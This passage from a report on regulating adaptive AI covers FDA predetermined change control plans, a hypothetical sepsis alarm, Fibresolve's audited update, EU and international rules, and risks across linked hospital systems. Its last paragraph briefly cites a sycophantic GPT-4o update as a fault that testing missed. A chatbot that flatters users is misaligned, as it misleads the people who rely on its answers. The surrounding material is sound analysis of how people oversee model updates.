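Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and that software approve the updates in between. A system that updates hourly would go through more than 17,000 updates in two years, so it would be better to limit the total change since the last review. For example, software could release an update if it changed the results for no more than 30 of the 1,000 stored sepsis cases, compared with the last version that people reviewed. A person would review any update that exceeded this limit,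 and the current version would stay in service until they decided. If one update in 100 needed review, people would carry out about 88 reviews a year for an hourly system.

A regulator may also have to authorise the limits in advance. People would still need to investigate complaints, inspect random samples of output and change the tests when they found a new kind of fault.

The sepsis alarm does not need hourly updates, because it gets fewer than one new sepsis case every two hours. With monthly updates, the hospital makes only 12 release decisions a year, so a senior doctor and an engineer can examine the results for each candidate update before it reaches the first ward.

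## Change plans approved in advance

In the US, the maker of a medical device generally has to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even if the updated device passes every test. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker that expects to change its device can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with it. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later carry out the planned changes without filing a new submission. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022.

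### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's current guidance dates from August 2025. As summarised by Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, it has the same structure as the December 2024 text. A plan consists of:

- a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change
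- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The protocol has four components. Data management covers where new data will come from, how the maker will establish the correct answers, and how it will keep test data away from the engineers who train the model. Retraining practices cover which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining. Performance evaluation covers the measures, pass marks, and statistical tests. Update procedures cover how a new version reaches users, what the maker tells them, how it monitors the device afterwards, and when it rolls back an update.

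In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified one, which protects against the slow decline that repeated approvals can cause. It also wants the plan to cover a limited number of specific changes, each linked to its own tests. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting input from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use.

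One of the FDA's hypothetical examples, similar to the sepsis alarm, is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. A retrained version that meets both conditions can go straight into use. In another scenario, retraining changes neither the false alarm rate nor sensitivity, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

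### Automatic updates, local updates and departures from the plan

The FDA accepts plans for changes made by people and will consider plans for changes made by software. It regards automatic updates as more complex and encourages makers to discuss them with the agency before applying. The 2024 text suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic updates, but doesn't specify what these should limit or how tightly.

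If copies of a device will change differently at different hospitals, the manufacturer has to explain in the plan which local conditions justify this. In another FDA example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular disorder and releases the new version only at the sites concerned. The guidance sets no maximum frequency for updates, so a plan can in principle cover continuous learning.

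When a version fails its tests, the maker should record the failure and not release that version. The maker may test again if the cause is unrelated to the plan. Releasing a significant change that is outside the plan, or that the maker did not develop and test as the plan requires, generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded". The FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

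If the ventilator company could no longer establish the correct answers by the method in its plan and used another one, that departure would require a new submission even if the model had no fault. Changing the plan itself usually requires one too. A maker does not have to carry out any of the updates in an authorised plan.

### A plan for the sepsis alarm

Suppose the maker of the sepsis alarm wants a plan for quarterly retraining, and also drafts one for nightly updates. In outline, the two plans might look like this:

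| Part of the plan | Retrained quarterly | Updated nightly |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Engineers retrain the model on the same kinds of input; every hospital gets the same version | Software adjusts the parameters at each hospital separately, within set limits |
| Data management | About 900 new sepsis cases from this hospital, with labels that doctors have spot-checked | 10 new sepsis cases, with labels taken directly from the records |
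| Retraining practices | Start from the last released version and mix in old cases | Take one small step each night; pause if the inputs look abnormal |
| Performance evaluation | Sensitivity at most 2 points below both the original and the last version; false-alarm rate at most 8% | The same limits, and changed results for at most 30 of the 1,000 stored sepsis cases compared with the original |
| Update procedures | One ward for two weeks, release notes for staff, previous version kept ready | Automatic release, a version log, automatic return to the last version that people reviewed |
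| Impact assessment | Effects of four updates a year, singly and together | Effects of any sequence of updates that the limits allow |

The quarterly plan is fairly easy to complete. Its weakest point is the test data, because the FDA says it should generally come from several sites that didn't supply the training data. The maker would have to add cases from other hospitals to the 1,000 it already has.

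The nightly plan is much harder to write, starting with the description. Nobody can list 365 changes in advance, so the maker has to describe a range of acceptable versions. The limit of 30 changed results defines such a range, and software can check it after any number of updates. But the limit also restricts what the alarm can learn. If patients changed so much that a good alarm would give different results for 40 of the stored cases, every useful update would fail, and the maker would need a new submission to widen the limit.

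The plan also has to fix how doctors decide who had sepsis, since the training labels depend on it, and the medical definition can change, as it did in 2016. With quarterly retraining, engineers would have weeks to notice that the records followed a new definition, but with nightly updates the alarm would start training on the new labels as soon as they arrived, and every later version might depart from the plan. The hospital would need to check for changes in how doctors record sepsis as well as for faulty readings.

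The FDA also asks what will stop engineers from gradually learning the test data as they reuse it. The quarterly plan uses the stored cases four times a year, and the nightly plan uses them 365 times a year at every hospital.

The FDA's paperwork for new device versions is impractical when there are thousands of versions a year that each last one day. The FDA recommends that a device's labelling include a summary of its current performance, and it asks how the maker will track adverse events for different updates. A new version also generally needs a new unique device identifier, the code hospitals and regulators use to trace a product.

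The earlier article *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* similarly concluded that rules written for slowly changing devices create minor problems for models that makers retrain occasionally and major ones for models that learn in real time or nearly so. The maker of the sepsis alarm could avoid most of the major problems by training a candidate every night but releasing one only once a quarter. The quarterly plan would then need few changes, because patients would encounter only four versions a year.

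### Fibresolve's second version

The maker of Fibresolve, the lung-disease tool mentioned earlier, has published the results of an update made under a change plan, which is rare. Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help doctors identify idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, before they resort to a biopsy. The original version used only the scan. The update added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses the original model.

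According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, which staff of the maker, IMVARIA, co-wrote, the plan set two kinds of pass mark. Sensitivity had to be significantly above 30% and specificity significantly above 80%. The new version also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original on either measure, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. IMVARIA tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

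| | Original version | Updated version | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed, but it correctly identified only three more patients with the disease and three more without it, and both differences could be due to chance. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, who are the hardest to diagnose, sensitivity was 11.8% for both versions.

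A margin of 10 points is wide for a tool with a sensitivity of 41%, and by itself would have allowed the new version to miss perhaps four more of the 83 patients. The 30% floor was stricter, because the new version had to identify at least 33 patients, only one fewer than the original did, to be significantly above it at the usual 5% level.

The 300 patients were also in the study that supported the original authorisation. Reusing them made the comparison precise, but their records were collected no later than 2018, so the test can't show how well the update works on today's patients and scanners. For this reason, the FDA asks makers how they will replace old data. Testing a third version on the same patients would also raise the problem of repeated testing.

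Fibresolve is weak evidence about learning in use, because IMVARIA trained the new model on the same group of patients as the old one, not on patients assessed with the tool since its release. But the update does show that a change plan can cover more than routine retraining, because IMVARIA also redesigned the software and added inputs.

### What authorised plans cover

Plans are rare but becoming more common. By the end of 2024, the FDA had authorised 15 AI devices with a plan, according to Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*. In radiology alone, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 devices with plans by April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025. These counts are approximate, because the FDA's database did not match the agency's published summaries for nine of the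 34 devices.

Most of the radiology plans cover retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. A few plans in other fields go further and change a device's stated uses. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, an FDA official told a conference session that the agency had authorised "a handful" of these, for example to add a compatible device or a human genetic variant.

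Outsiders can learn only some of what makers have promised. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined the 43 plans authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch reports that 72% of them had public descriptions covering the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the maker would notify users. In the radiology review, no public summary mentioned continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, but a hospital choosing a product can't check them.

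No authorised device is publicly known to learn continuously. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the US market were locked, and later surveys of change plans identify no exception. The device summaries give too little detail to rule one out completely. The radiology summaries averaged five on an eight-point scale of how fully they documented the plan, and at least one scored zero.

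### Changes nobody foresaw

The main criticism of these plans is that they cover only changes a maker can anticipate. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a comment co-written by an employee of the device maker Philips, argues that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate changes, and that a plan's flexibility in practice depends on what the regulator will accept. For example, no plan would have covered the change in the intensive-care monitor that unexpectedly learned to predict instability.

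This objection is weaker for ordinary retraining. A maker doesn't need to know what next year's patients will look like if it can specify how it will retrain the model and what results would be good enough. The objection is stronger for new abilities and new uses, but those changes also most need outside review, since nobody has tested them. For continuous learning, the main problem is evidence. The maker of the sepsis alarm can foresee the nightly updates but still can't show that each version is good.

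In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about the benefits and risks of generative AI devices before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would help with changes that nobody can specify in advance. It would suit products that get fast and reliable feedback, which the sepsis alarm does not, because outcomes arrive late and treatment distorts them.

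### Effects on other systems

An update can follow its plan exactly and still cause trouble elsewhere. The surgical risk model and ward alarm described earlier belong to a chain of four systems, each from a different vendor, in CERRE's example:

- System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
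- System C watches patients on the ward, with tighter alarm thresholds for those at high risk.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

Suppose A's maker recalibrates it under an approved plan, and 100 elderly patients who would have been rated high-risk now correctly get a low rating. System C then applies its looser thresholds to them. Suppose C catches 90% of deteriorating patients with tight thresholds but only 70% with loose ones. If 10 of the 100 deteriorate, C now misses three instead of one. B is also less cautious with these patients, and D may send some of them home sooner.

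The FDA's guidance covers part of this problem. Makers have to assess how a change affects other functions of the same device, and the FDA asks whether the software needs testing with other equipment that uses its output. But A's maker may not know that its customers have connected A to C, or how C sets its thresholds. CERRE points to the EU AI Act's rules on monitoring after sale, which require providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. That analysis would normally begin only after the update had reached patients.

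The hospital is in the best position to prevent the harm, because it connected the systems. Before accepting an update to any of the four, it could run stored patient data through all of them and compare the final alarms and discharges with the previous ones. To do this, it needs advance notice and the right to delay the update. The FDA asks makers whether users will be able to opt out of updates, but doesn't require an opt-out. If users can opt out, the maker has to support several versions at once. If a system updated every night, the hospital would have to repeat the whole test every night.

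### Plans in Europe and elsewhere

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change plans to the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Makers could carry out predefined changes without a new authorisation, much as in the US. The AI Act already exempts changes that a provider planned at the outset, but medical devices must also satisfy the device rules, under which an update may count as a significant change. By late August 2026, Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the proposal. The EU had meanwhile adopted the Digital Omnibus, which delays the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices until August 2028.

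A maker preparing for both laws has little guidance on how detailed its change plan must be. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define its planned changes, and that the FDA's model is the best developed. The comment on the EU reform adds that the proposal doesn't address open-ended learning. It recommends that the Commission define the evidence and monitoring that plans require, and what should trigger reassessment when a change falls outside a plan. The proposal includes regulatory sandboxes, in which makers and regulators could try out adaptive devices together for a limited time. Sandboxes might produce some of the missing evidence about continuous learning, but they are not a route to general sale.

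In 2023, the FDA and the UK and Canadian regulators jointly published five principles for change plans. Plans should be limited in scope, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the device's whole life. Canada accepts plans as part of a licence application. Under Japan's scheme, introduced in 2020, the regulator confirms a plan and the maker then gives notice a set number of days before each planned change. This gives the regulator a chance to intervene, which the American system lacks, but the notice period would be hard to reconcile with nightly releases.

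Countries' systems for approving change plans in advance may become more alike. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on what regulators should consider and what makers' plans should contain. A shared format would spare makers from writing a separate plan for each country, though each regulator would still decide which changes to accept.

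### Beyond medical AI

Change plans can cover products without AI. Carvalho and colleagues found that 53 devices had plans at the end of 2024, so the 15 with AI were a minority. The AI Act's exemption for planned changes also applies outside medicine, including to software that ranks job applicants. A provider could commit in advance to retraining the software once a year on applications of the same kind, and to releasing the new version only if its accuracy and results for each demographic group stayed within stated limits.

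A plan needs four things to work elsewhere: a defined purpose, a tested starting version, measurable pass marks, and someone outside the company who can refuse the plan or penalise departures from it. Factory inspection meets the first three conditions fairly well. A camera used to detect scratches has one task, and its owner can keep a fixed set of labelled parts to test each update. For machines with safety functions, the assessors who already examine self-evolving systems in the EU could also examine the plan.

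Coding assistants have the data but usually no outside approval. Cursor's five-hour cycle of training, testing and release already resembles a change plan, except that Cursor writes the tests, judges the results and can change either at any time. If a company published its rules, an independent auditor could hold it to them. This would take much less work than reviewing each of nearly 1,800 releases a year.

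Change plans are hardest to write for general-purpose chatbots. CERRE notes that such systems generally lack an initial assessment that defines their intended purpose, so there is no agreed baseline for judging a change. People use them for thousands of tasks, and no list of pass marks could cover every fault, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update illustrates. A hospital that used a chatbot only to summarise patients' notes could still write a plan for that task and, if the provider kept the old version available, continue using it until the new one had passed.
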